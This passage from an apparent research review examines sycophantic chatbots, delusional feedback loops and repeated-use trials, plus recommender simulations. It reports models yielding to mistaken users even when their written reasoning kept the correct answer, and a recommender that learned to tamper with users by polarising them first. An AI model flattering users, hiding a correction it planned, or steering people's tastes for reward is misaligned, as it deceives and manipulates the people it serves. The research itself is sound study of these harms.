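Each individual still becomes more certain. Of 100 people who start where Ana did, about 60 end up sure that teaching suits them and 40 end up sure that it does not, regardless of which is true. An impartial bot would bring nearly all of them to the right answer. A researcher who measured only the group's average belief would miss the growing certainty, because the average stays the same.

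The result differs slightly if the bot always picks the most supportive story, as in the model by Chandra and colleagues. Ana would then hear a happy story 60% of the time, and her average belief would rise to 61.5%. The whole group would shift a little toward the side it already favoured.

To test their account, Batista and Griffiths adapted a classic puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. They showed 557 people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to guess the rule, which was that all three numbers are even. Most people guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose its sequences.

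| How the chatbot chose examples | People who found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Told to contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Told to confirm the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The default chatbot behaved much like the one instructed to confirm. Its users found the rule a fifth as often as people who saw random examples, and they finished more confident than they began. Users of a version told to be enthusiastic and make people feel clever, with no instruction about examples, found the rule 11.8% of the time. The choice of examples therefore seems to have hindered discovery more than praise did. The confirming chatbot chose only sequences that fitted the true rule, like the truthful but selective bot in the simulations.

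Confidence presumably fell so much in the random group because some participants learned that their first guess was wrong and had not found a better one. In that group, 16% gave no final rating, compared with 2% in the confirming group. The puzzle is abstract, and the experiment had only three rounds. GPT-5.1 may also have treated each guess as a request for examples that fit it, which would be obedience more than flattery, though the effect on the user is the same.

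### A belief with two resting places

The closest relative of a recommender model came in June 2026. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, describe the user by a single number, H, the logarithm of the odds that she gives to a delusional view. At H = 0 she is at 50%, and positive values favour the delusion. Two forces act on H. Feedback from the assistant pushes it away from zero, and the user's ordinary judgement pulls it back. If her judgement favours neither view, the equation is:

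rate of change of H = a × H − 2r × sinh(H)

Here a is the strength of the feedback and r measures how readily the user changes her mind without the assistant. The function sinh(H) is almost equal to H near zero and grows exponentially further out. A small leaning therefore grows only if a is greater than 2r. In that case 50% is unstable, and the belief settles at one of two points, one on each side of 50%. Otherwise every leaning shrinks toward zero.

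The model by Kalimeris and colleagues has no such threshold, because its user has no judgement of their own to pull their preferences back. Some pull of this kind is plausible in real users, since the effects of persuasive conversations mostly fade within months.

Crossing the threshold is not enough to produce delusional certainty. With r = 0.5, the value Ghosh and colleagues use for their symmetric case, the threshold is a = 1. The belief settles at 68% when a = 1.1, 84% when a = 1.5 and 90% when a = 2. Holding it at 99% would require a to be nearly 11. The user in Chandra and colleagues' model reaches 99% far more easily because that user never forgets anything.

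The feedback strength a is the assistant's tendency to echo multiplied by the user's love of flattery. Only the product enters the equation, so a record of someone's beliefs could not show which factor was responsible. Other parameters set the user's prior leaning, the weight she puts on cited sources, how authentic those sources are and how much they vary. Ghosh and colleagues chose all the values by hand rather than fitting them to data, and they do not say how much real time one time unit in the equation represents. The model shows that a threshold can exist, but it gives no reason to think any real assistant is above or below it.

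A model with fitted parameters does exist for an extreme group. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) analysed 390,447 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. They used a language model to label whether each message endorsed a delusion, then estimated how much each endorsement raised the odds of further ones and how quickly that influence faded.

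| Influence | Strength at first | Turns until half is gone | Average accumulated influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A model in which the chatbot influenced the user fitted the logs much better than one in which it only echoed the user, so the loop seems to run in both directions. The user's effect on the chatbot was strong but brief. Over a whole conversation, the largest influence was the chatbot's consistency with what it had already written. Neither the Bayesian models nor the equation with two equilibria includes this effect. If it is real, an assistant that stopped mirroring its user could still sustain a delusion by staying consistent with its own earlier replies.

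The numbers come from 19 people who donated their logs to a study of chatbot harm, and the order of messages cannot prove cause. Human raters also disagreed with the label for about a third of the user messages marked as delusional. Still, the chatbot messages in such logs do look like flattery. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages.

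### Whether people follow along

In these models, amplification can arise without preference vectors or a catalogue. It instead requires a user who gives weight to the assistant's agreement and an assistant that agrees often enough. Two experiments tested how users respond to agreement, and both found a weaker response than the Bayesian models assume.

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, showed 377 Americans photographs of faces and asked how likely each person was to be over 21. An AI then answered "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimate. Across 60,252 pairs of initial and final estimates, beliefs moved toward the AI's answer by 7 percentage points on average.

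Once people were about 62% sure that someone was over 21, hearing the AI agree changed their confidence by roughly zero on average, whereas the ideal user in the simulations would have gone from 62% to 71%. Disagreement from the AI changed people's confidence most when they were nearly certain, which would also work against a loop. If this pattern held in conversation, agreement would raise a user's confidence in a belief from 50% to a little over 60%, but no further.

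This result may not hold for chatbots, because each face was a separate question with a single verdict and no reasons, while a chatbot can give a new argument every time it agrees. The result is also an average, and only 47% of the participants individually met the test for such a cut-off.

The other experiment used real conversations. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave each of 1,500 people ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger and whether to support a policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with an AI before making it, and others decided without a chat.

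The AI was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning, and it produced 63% more supporting arguments than opposing ones. Yet the conversations moved people away from their initial leanings and left the two sides' choices 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted the opposite.

When Conlon and Schwardmann told the AI to be more agreeable, the gap grew from 29 points to 59 and the moderating effect shrank. So sycophancy pushed people toward their leanings, as the models predict, but their choices were still no more polarised than without a chat.

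These results are consistent if people learn more from arguments they had not considered. With 163 supporting arguments for every 100 opposing ones, the opposing ones have the larger total effect if each moves a person more than 1.63 times as far. That is plausible for someone who has already thought of the reasons for their own side, and a contradiction should carry extra weight when it comes from a known flatterer. People also seemed better informed after the chat, since their accuracy on tasks with a correct answer improved by 0.12 standard deviations.

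The experiment had one short conversation per decision, so it could not have detected a loop that needs a dozen rounds. Its participants also differed from the people in the delusion cases. Conlon and Schwardmann did check whether heavy users were more vulnerable and found that people who used AI at least weekly moved further toward the middle than others.

### How often assistants agree

Chandra and colleagues put π at 50–70% for leading models, based on *SycEval*, a 2025 test with medical and mathematical questions. That estimate is probably too high for their purpose. Batista and Griffiths report that *SycEval* found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases, but the models changed a correct answer to a wrong one in only 14.7%. Another 2025 test measured something closer to echoing, and found that when a user stated a wrong answer as their opinion, models from seven families agreed 63.7%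 of the time on average, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%.

The best figures for everyday use in 2026 come from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), which used software to grade about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude what to do in their own lives. About 9% contained sycophantic behaviour, such as agreeing that a partner was at fault after hearing one side. The share was 25% for questions about relationships and 38% for questions about spirituality. It was 18% when the user pushed back and 9% otherwise.

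These percentages count conversations with at least one sycophantic episode, so the rate per reply is lower. Anthropic also used one of its own models as the grader. With those caveats, the rate of sycophancy in typical advice seems to be below the one-sixth level at which the simulated loop starts to sustain itself, while the rates for relationships and spirituality may be closer to it.

Assistants behave differently when the user persists. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a confident but mistaken user who never gives in and finds a new argument each turn. Some conversations started from a false premise, such as the idea that traffic lights use weight sensors in the road, and others from a stereotype. For each kind, the table gives the share of 100 conversations in which the assistant had asserted the user's error as a general truth.

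| Assistant | False premise, within 5 turns | False premise, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

A few percentage points of the false-premise figures come from assistants that never stated the correct answer. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged all the conversations, including its own, though a human annotator agreed with 88% of a sample of its verdicts. The assistants often seem to have known the correct answer when they gave way. Where Tang and colleagues could read a model's written reasoning, it still contained the correct position in 50–89% of the turns they analysed in which the model gave way. DeepSeek's reasoning about the traffic lights described agreement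 as a lie and planned a correction, but its reply left the correction out. Emotional appeals weakened the assistant's position more often than any other tactic.

Models can also agree more with a user's doubt than with a user's belief. *CheatBench* (2026) asks models for a probability, with and without a line stating the user's belief, and measures how far the estimate moves toward the user's view as a share of the available distance. Claude Fable, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini moved 1–7% of the way toward a user who believed the event would happen, but 22–34% toward one who doubted it. DeepSeek moved 46–51% in both directions. A loop built on the first three models would amplify doubt much more than belief, which a single value of π cannot represent.

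Newer models often score better on sycophancy than their predecessors. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that ChatGPT-5 was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o in a benchmark of 20-turn conversations. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on situations in which users push back, and found half as much sycophancy in its relationship advice as in Opus 4.6's. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports average scores of 1.77 for Claude Opus 5 and 1.60 for Opus 5.5 on an automated audit scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. However, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and found no clear trend over time.

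Companies may not gain much by making assistants more agreeable than they already are. Participants in that experiment rated the extra-sycophantic AI as less useful and less enjoyable, and were slightly less willing to use it again. This is consistent with Facebook's finding that engagement rose when the recommender followed some users' reactions less closely.

In the Bayesian simulations, the user voices each view with a probability equal to her degree of belief in it, and the bot flatters her at a constant rate. Measured rates of flattery, however, rise when users argue back, so the loop is probably strongest for people who already hold a view firmly enough to defend it for many turns. In Anthropic's data, users pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships and in about 15% of conversations about other subjects.

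## What experiments with repeated assistant use have measured

A feedback loop needs many rounds to build up, but most experiments on sycophancy and persuasion gave people a single conversation. Since 2025, several teams have run trials in which people talked to an assistant repeatedly over five days to four weeks. The recommender models predict how the results of such a trial should change from week to week.

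### What the models predict for a trial

Suppose one group has 12 sessions, four a week, with an assistant that favours some habit. A comparison group talks to an assistant that does not favour it. Everyone starts with an affinity of 0.30 for the habit, and in the comparison group it stays there. Under biased assimilation, the gap between the groups depends on the step size:

| Step size | Gap after week 1 | Gap after week 2 | Gap after week 3 |
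|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Starts at 0.30 and halves after every session | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The gap keeps widening if the step size is fixed, but if the step size shrinks, the gap opens in the first week and then levels off. The final gaps are almost equal, so a trial that surveys people only at the end cannot distinguish the two cases.

There are reasons to expect the step size to shrink. Lankireddy and colleagues justify their shrinking step size with psychological evidence that early experiences affect preferences most and that established preferences tend to stabilise. Dean and Morgenstern's step size shrinks more slowly than the one in the table, and they relate it to averaging over everything the user has seen. If someone judges an assistant by the average of all sessions so far, the second session makes up half of that average when it happens, and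 the twelfth makes up a twelfth.

Hedonic adaptation, the pull back toward a baseline, would make the gap open and then close. Under biased assimilation, where matching content to the user drives the change, an assistant that knows each person's leanings should move people further than one that treats everybody alike. Under mere exposure, repetition alone is enough to change preferences.

### Three weeks with an agreeable assistant

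Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, tested repeated agreement directly. They built three assistants from GPT-4o. They instructed the sycophantic one to agree with users and support their views. For the neutral one, a second pass through the model removed any remaining validation from each reply. The challenging one questioned users' reasoning. The team randomly assigned 1,364 Americans, a sample matched to the census, to one of the three assistants or to a group without AI that only filled in surveys at the start and end.

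People with an assistant had 12 conversations over three weeks, each on a personal subject such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The team chose situations in which the user was considering or had already done something possibly unwise, because the assistant's agreement could then do harm. The assistants kept no memory between conversations.

Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to take a personal problem to their assistant and to close friends and family. They still preferred friends and family, but by 0.37 points less on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. This is a difference of 0.19 standard deviations (d = 0.19). If you picked one person at random from each group, the one with the sycophantic assistant would lean further toward the AI about 55% of the time.

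The difference was present early and lasted all three weeks, as expected if the step size shrinks. The survey before the trial covered AI chatbots in general, while the weekly surveys covered the assigned one, so the data cannot show whether the difference arose in the first conversation or the fourth.

The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with its real-world social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of seven against 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20), although it spent as much time with other people. Its members may have judged the people in their lives less favorably by comparison with the assistant. Participants in the neutral group felt better understood by people than by the assistant, with a gap of 0.56 points, but in the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13. A statistical analysis linked the lower satisfaction to this narrower gap, though it cannot prove the cause. Ibrahim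 and colleagues preregistered satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so this result needs replication more than the one about advice.

Compared with the neutral assistant, the sycophantic one had no detectable effect on intellectual humility, which is a person's readiness to accept that they may be wrong (d = 0.01). People's certainty in their own views was higher than in the challenging group but did not differ from the neutral group's. Participants also did not come to rate themselves more favourably against the average person. If repeated agreement had created an amplifying loop, these measures should have changed. Twelve sessions may be too few, or people may discount agreement on questions where they already know their own reasons.

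One measure did grow as a fixed step size predicts. Participants felt slightly better understood by their assistant over the weeks, and this feeling grew faster in the sycophantic group than in the neutral one. The assistants had no memory, so memory cannot explain the increase.

In a separate study, 500 people had short conversations with all three assistants, under neutral labels and in random order, and picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic one was picked 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it mostly said it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

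### Larger effects from single conversations

Shorter experiments have found larger effects on people's judgement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three, with 2,405 people in total, for *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In the live experiment, described in their 2025 preprint, 800 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with an AI for eight rounds. Those who talked to a sycophantic AI rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one. They were also 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising, but trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again.

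Part of this difference may come from what the sycophantic AI was compared with. In a second experiment, 804 people read about someone else's conflict and the AI's verdict on it. The non-sycophantic AI sided with the human consensus that the user was wrong, and the gap in perceived rightness doubled to 2.04 points. An AI that argues against users can lower their confidence, and that drop is included in the measured effect of sycophancy when such an AI is the comparison. Ibrahim and colleagues, whose neutral AI neither agreed nor disagreed, also tested conflicts in a single-conversation experiment with 1,099 people. The sycophantic AI did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues asked different questions, so both results can be right.

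In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) had 3,285 people talk briefly with chatbots about gun control, abortion, immigration or universal healthcare. Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect, so this is another case in which opposition did not backfire.

The third of these experiments, reported by Hedrih (2026) in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, compared chatbots that supplied facts with ones that only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts caused most of the change in attitudes, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. In the number puzzle, the chatbot's choice of examples also mattered more than its praise. This may explain why certainty rose in the political experiments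 but not over three weeks of personal advice. A chatbot can offer many new facts about gun control but few about whether someone should keep a friend, because nearly everything it knows about the friendship comes from the user.

### Does knowing the user add anything?

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, mainly varied personalisation. The 992 people in the analysis talked with an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One group's AI received a growing summary of each person's earlier conversations. Another group's AI received a description of each person based on a long questionnaire about their personality, habits and life events. A control group's AI had no information from outside the current conversation.

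People's feelings of closeness to the AI rose by about 0.15 points each day, and no faster in either personalised group than in the control group. Averaged over the week, closeness was 4.16 without personalisation, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the questionnaire. Perceived competence and usefulness rose in the same way in all groups. Both personalised groups rated their AI as much more tailored to them than the control group did, so the personalisation was noticeable.

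The study had no group without AI, so it cannot show how much of the rise came from talking to the AI. People also answered the same questions five days in a row, got used to the task and spent a week thinking about their relationships, any of which could have raised the ratings. The analysis fitted a straight line through the sessions, which cannot show whether the rise was slowing.

Participants seemed to disclose more about themselves when the assistant had memory. Software counted the pieces of personal information in each participant's messages, such as opinions, feelings and experiences. The count rose by about 0.16 per session in the control group and 0.25 in the memory group. Over the whole week, the memory group averaged 3.34 disclosures and the control group 3.04, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The memory group did not describe its conversations as any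 more intimate. Akbulut and colleagues had not registered the count as a main outcome, so the result is tentative and worth following up. If the effect holds, it matters for the memory loop, because an assistant that gets more information each day has more to put in its notes.

However, after the first session, both personalised groups were less inclined to take the AI's advice than the control group. The memory group's AI had no earlier sessions to draw on at that point, so it differed from the control group's AI only in being told to personalise. The team suggests that people resist an AI that acts as if it knows them. The questionnaire group's readiness to take advice then rose faster than the control group's, which closed much of the gap.

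Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had reached a similar result over four weeks in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. About half of their roughly 2,000 British participants used an AI that had summaries of their past conversations. These participants rated how well the AI seemed to remember them at 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 among the others. Memory made no difference to how likeable, engaging or helpful participants found the AI, or to their mental health, but it made the AI seem slightly more like a friend, by three points out of 100.

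Together with the small gains from tailored political arguments, these results count against the prediction that a profile of the user makes an assistant much more influential. They leave open whether matching answers to the user has any effect. The summaries gave the model facts about the person, but the trials did not train it to use those facts to please or persuade that person, whereas a recommender's policy is designed to pick what the user will like. The sycophantic assistant may be the closer equivalent, since it matched its answers to the user's view as soon as the user stated it, and it had a measurable effect without a stored profile.

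### Liking fades and attachment grows

The trial by Kirk and colleagues offers the most detailed time course, with ratings after 20 weekday sessions. The team adjusted the activations of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, much as UPSHIFT does, to make it more or less relationship-seeking. A relationship-seeking model showed warmth, humour, simulated emotion and interest in a bond. Some participants discussed their emotional lives and others debated British policy.

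At the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to about four points, because people had come to like the relationship-seeking versions slightly less and the relationship-avoiding ones more. If both trends continued in a straight line, the gap would close after about 11 more sessions. Ratings of helpfulness hardly differed between the two throughout. Moderately relationship-seeking versions did best, and the most intense setting put people off.

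Attachment, by contrast, increased. Every Friday, people rated how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. Users of the relationship-seeking AI were sadder by six points on average, and the difference grew over the month. By the end of the month, they also intended to seek AI companionship more than the other group, by 5.8 points. A single session had no such effect a month later, which is evidence that repetition matters. Psychologists describe this combination as wanting something more while liking it less, and 23% of individual participants showed it.

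The growing sadness may have come from people knowing that they were about to lose access, since it rose in every group and mainly in the final week. A fixed step size would not produce a jump at the end.

| Outcome and groups compared | What happened to the gap | Closest prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Turning to the AI over close others for advice, sycophantic or neutral (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Opened early, then held | Shrinking step size |
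| Seeing the AI as a friend, relationship-seeking or avoiding (Kirk and colleagues) | Opened in the first week, then held | Shrinking step size |
| Feeling understood by the AI, sycophantic or neutral (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Widened over three weeks | Fixed step size |
| Personal details disclosed, memory or none (Akbulut and colleagues) | Widened over five days | Fixed step size |
| How engaging the AI is, relationship-seeking or avoiding (Kirk and colleagues) | Shrank from 11 points to 4 | Hedonic adaptation |
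| Closeness to the AI, memory or none (Akbulut and colleagues) | Never opened | None |

No single update rule fits all the results in the table. A recommender model normally applies one update rule and one step size to the whole preference vector, which predicts that all of a person's tastes will follow the same kind of curve. In these trials, different attitudes toward the same assistant followed different curves, sometimes in the same people. Results also differed between studies. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people felt increasingly understood by their AI, whereas in the trial by Kirk and colleagues this feeling declined by 1.7 points a week, and faster with the relationship-seeking AI. The two studies used different models and topics, and either could explain the difference.

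### Where people take their problems

Across the repeated-use trials, the most consistent changes were in people's opinions of the assistant and whether they would use it again. Measures of their general outlook, such as intellectual humility, mostly did not change.

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to a five-minute chat with one or the other, regardless of their preference. People rated the AI's support above the human's only if they had chosen the AI. But talking to an AI made people more willing to choose one next time, whether or not they had wanted one at first.

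Biased assimilation does not easily explain this result, because it implies that people who start out preferring a human should move further from the AI. The result fits operant conditioning, which depends on expectations. Someone who expects little of a chatbot and gets a sympathetic reply has a good reason to revise their opinion. The revision should be largest at the start, since after a few sessions they know what to expect. That would produce the early jump and levelling off without any change in taste.

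Shi and colleagues then ran a 28-day study with OpenAI in which 981 people had daily five-minute conversations with an AI. Participants' preferences for discussing personal matters shifted from humans toward AI, but only when the conversations were personal. Akbulut and colleagues found something similar over five days. Their participants were afterwards more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. Comfort with human advisers had fallen in the control and memory groups, but not in the questionnaire group.

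Recommender models have no variable for whether Ana would rather ask her sister what to watch. Some work on recommenders studies when users leave a service, but not how they choose between advisers who may tell them different things. If Ana asks an assistant about her career because her sister is harder to talk to, she may not hear from the one person who would have reminded her how much she disliked her last teaching job.

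This allows a loop that the recommender models lack. A good experience leads Ana to ask the assistant more often, which gives it more chances to influence her, even if its answers and her other tastes stay the same. The trials could not fully measure this loop because the researchers fixed the number of sessions in advance. Participants who became keener on the AI could not have more than twelve conversations with it, and those who lost interest had a financial reason to continue.

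### What usage logs add

Logs of ordinary use avoid the fixed schedule of an experiment. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024. Across all users, simple lookups fell from 62% of conversations to 49%, and sentences grew longer. Most of this trend came from new users with different habits. Individual users barely changed, and the length of their sentences, for example, rose by only 6–10%.

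Comparing only the first and last months of the logs would not be enough to show that Copilot was changing its users. The logs did show one modest change within individuals, who used Copilot for 10–30% fewer kinds of task and subject over time. This resembles the narrowing that recommender models predict, but people may simply have learned what Copilot was good for.

*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) examined how people word their requests in a large collection of chat logs. Habits formed within three to five sessions, and users kept reusing phrases they had tried early on. This again suggests a step size that shrinks quickly. But neither study measured opinions or tastes, and a user's beliefs about the answer could change while they keep asking the same kind of question. Averages would also hide users who moved in opposite directions.

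Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, came closer to measuring influence. They used software to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The most common severe rating, for potential to distort beliefs, applied to fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had submitted as feedback, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. That could reflect a change in the assistant, in its users' trust or in who sends feedback. Because the software rated each conversation separately, it could not track individual users over time.

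### Small effects over a few weeks

The trials lasted at most four weeks, half as long as the covert-persuasion experiment, and their main effects were small. With roughly 340 people in each group, the effect on advice-seeking (d = 0.19) has an uncertainty range of about 0.04 to 0.34, and an effect that small is hard to track from week to week. If it grew at a steady rate, it would exceed three standard deviations after a year, and nearly everyone with a sycophantic assistant would prefer the assistant to their friends. If it levelled off in the first week, it would still be 0.19 after a year. The effect appeared early, which favours levelling off, but three weeks of data cannot rule out slow continued growth.

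Other features of the trials affect the estimates in different directions. Payment kept people talking to an AI they might otherwise have abandoned, so the average participant got more exposure than they would have chosen. Heavy users of real assistants, however, get far more exposure than the 5 to 20 minutes a day typical of these trials, and they choose their own AI. Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics where agreement was likely to matter and told their model to agree, so an ordinary assistant would probably have a weaker effect on an ordinary question. About 16% of their participants with an AI did not finish all 12 sessions, although dropout rates did not differ significantly between groups.

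Almost all the outcomes are also answers to survey questions. For behavioural evidence of attachment, Kirk and colleagues let people spend extra time at the end of the study saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. People were about twice as likely to do so after a month of conversations as after a single conversation, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two studies. The clearest gap is the lack of a trial that lets people decide how often to return and records whom they ask.

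## Do assistants push users toward being easier to satisfy?

In the trials of repeated use, researchers told each assistant how to behave. Companies leave more of an assistant's behaviour to training, which strengthens whatever earns reward. An assistant can earn more reward by giving better answers or when its users become easier to please. Recommender models predict that systems will push users to become easier to please, especially under long-horizon optimisation, which counts future rewards.

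Carroll and colleagues attribute this drift to both an uneven supply of content and the stronger engagement of people with strong tastes. Their simulation makes content equally plentiful for every taste, so it tests only a version of the second cause.

### A feed that moves its users

Each simulated user's preferences are a two-dimensional vector of length one, so a single angle describes them. An angle also represents each item. A user's affinity for an item is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. All users start near 130°. At each step the system shows a feed, and the user picks an item at random, with better odds for items they like.

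How random the pick is depends on the user's tastes. Users choose most predictably at 80° and 270°. If a feed offered every kind of item equally, the choice formula implies that a user at 80° would have an average affinity of 0.45 for the items they picked, and a user at 270° an average of 0.86. The system would score almost twice as high with the second user, although the catalogue is no better for them.

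The recommender can change users' tastes because users expect future feeds to look like the current one and tend to adopt tastes that would suit those feeds. Carroll and colleagues trained a myopic recommender and a long-horizon one, each with and without a penalty for changing users' tastes. The table gives users' total scores for the items they picked, judged by three sets of tastes.

| System | By users' tastes at the time | By the tastes they started with | By the tastes they would have had with a random feed |
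|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system scored highest when its choices were judged by users' tastes at the time, but slightly below zero when they were judged by users' initial tastes. It had moved most users toward 270°, and a user whose tastes were still at the original 130° would score an item there at −0.77. The penalty, which made all three scores count equally in training, reduced the score for current tastes by about 30% and raised the other two a great deal. A company that measures only engagement would see only the score for current tastes, in the first column, and would release the system that shifts users' tastes the most.

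A real company cannot observe its users' tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a network to estimate them from past choices. The network estimated that the long-horizon system scored 1.28 when judged by users' starting tastes. This understated the damage, but the network still ranked the penalised system above the long-horizon one.

The result shows that this kind of drift can happen, but not how common it is, because Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a set-up in which changing users' preferences would be rewarded. They also expect real people's preferences to change partly through beliefs about the world, which the simulated users do not have.

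### Polarising users first

In the circle simulation, users' preferences shift toward what the feed shows them. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) instead studies a system that gains by showing people what they dislike. The paper defines user tampering as a recommender changing a person's opinions to increase their later engagement. Its test compares a system trained on users whose opinions recommendations can change with one trained on users whose opinions they cannot. If the two would ever recommend different things in the same situation, the first is exploiting its influence.

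The simulated feed shows a user 30 political posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking a centrist or right-wing one. Each right-wing post they see raises their chance of clicking later left-wing posts, up to 75%. Left-wing posts likewise make right-wing users more likely to click right-wing posts. The recommender uses Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much total reward each choice leads to.

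The trained system used roughly the first quarter of the session to identify which side the user was on. In the second quarter it mostly showed posts from the opposing side, although users clicked on few of them. It then switched to the user's own side for the second half. It did the same with users who were not in its training, but not with centrists, because the simulation gave it no way to polarise them.

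The length of the session matters. Suppose seven right-wing posts are enough to raise the strongly left-wing user's click rate on left-wing posts from 40% to 75%. Each right-wing post gets an average of 0.3 fewer clicks than a left-wing post would have, so showing seven loses 2.1 clicks. Each later left-wing post gets 0.35 more clicks than before, so six of them make up the loss. A system that maximized clicks over only the next dozen posts would have no reason to show the right-wing posts.

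The gain from tampering was small, even over 30 posts. A rule that recommended at random for ten posts, and then stuck with whichever source had done best, achieved a similar total. But the Q-learning system learned to tamper each time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it, so a developer cannot assume that a system won't learn a manipulative strategy just because an honest one does almost as well.

This strategy relies on backfire, which most experiments with assistants contradict. But a system could still give up reward now to have a more rewarding user later, if it had some other way of changing the user that gained more reward than it gave up.

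### What an easily satisfied user looks like

An assistant can write for any taste, so a lack of existing material on a subject is no reason to steer Ana away from it. But the assistant's skill is uneven, which could have a similar effect. If it handles contract law better than pension rules, a user who asks only about contracts will be happier with it. The second cause, that some users engage more than others, still applies, but a satisfied user of an assistant differs from a keen viewer. At least five changes in a user would raise the same assistant's score.

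| Change in the user | Why reward rises | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Checks less | The user notices fewer mistakes, so fewer replies get a bad rating | Plant errors in replies and count how many the user catches |
| Asks simpler things | The assistant succeeds more often | Have judges grade the difficulty of the same person's requests over time |
| Accepts lower standards | The same reply earns a higher rating | Ask people to rate a fixed set of replies before and after months of use |
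| Wants validation | Agreement takes no research and is always available | Offer a supportive and a critical reply to the same message, and record which one people choose |
| Holds settled views | The assistant can predict which answer will please | Ask the same questions several times and see how much the answers vary |

If users check replies less often, an assistant's ratings could improve a lot without it making fewer mistakes. Suppose 20% of its replies contain a mistake, and a user gives a bad rating whenever they find one. If they check half the replies, 10% get a bad rating, and if they check one in ten, only 2% do. If the user kept checking half the replies, the company would have to cut the error rate from 20% to 4% to get the same improvement.

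Some evidence suggests that people approve of handing over judgement. Sharma and colleagues examined some conversations in which users repeatedly asked Claude what to say to a romantic partner and used its messages almost word for word. Among conversations that users submitted as feedback, those with at least a moderate potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up than the baseline. Some people who sent messages drafted by the assistant later regretted it, saying the words weren't theirs, but ratings given before then can't reflect that regret. The higher ratings may also mean that people sincerely want to defer. Checking less is reasonable when an assistant has become more accurate, so researchers would have to compare how often people check its answers with how often it is wrong.

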